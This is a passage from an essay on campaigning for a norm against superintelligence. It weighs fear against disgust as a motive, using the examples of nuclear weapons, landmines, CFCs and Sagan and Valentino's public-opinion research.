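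The point about targets is convincing, since campaigns against AI art or a local data centre may do nothing about superintelligence. But a warning can help a company's marketing and still be true, and many people who give it do not work for AI companies. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about catastrophe did not make people less concerned about present harms.

Luccioni and LaCroix go further and argue that if "AI" is not a single class of technology, policy meant to govern it must fail. That is too strong, because the Chemical Weapons Convention covers a huge variety of substances, including ones with peaceful uses, by defining a chemical weapon largely by its purpose. Their criticism better supports naming a specific target, as the Statement on Superintelligence does, although they doubt that superintelligence will ever exist.

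### Fear in place of disgust

Catastrophe from superintelligence is also abstract. Campaigners against superintelligence have only arguments and forecasts, with no equivalent of the photographs of injured people that the campaign against landmines had. A disaster large enough to convince everyone might leave nobody able to respond.

Hiroshima shows that even a visible catastrophe does not create a norm by itself. Americans' later fear of fallout or a Soviet attack probably did more to turn them against nuclear weapons. Governments also agreed to cut CFCs before ozone loss had caused a visible disaster. AI incidents short of a catastrophe, such as the hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026, could make the danger feel more real.

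Sagan and Valentino have since tested whether fear persuades people better than morality. In a study published in 2025, they showed Americans arguments for and against using nuclear weapons together, as people would hear them in a real debate. Counterarguments cancelled most of the effects, but the warning about setting a precedent still reduced support for using the weapons. Moral and legal arguments did much less, according to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, published by CISAC, the Stanford research centre where Sagan works.

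Fear of harm can therefore play part of the role that sceptics assign to disgust. Grace gives the equivalent warning about superintelligence, that it could destroy its own makers. But unlike disgust, this fear depends on what people believe about the risk. If a company convinced them that it could control a superintelligence, or that China was about to build one regardless, the same concern for their own safety could lead them to support building it first.
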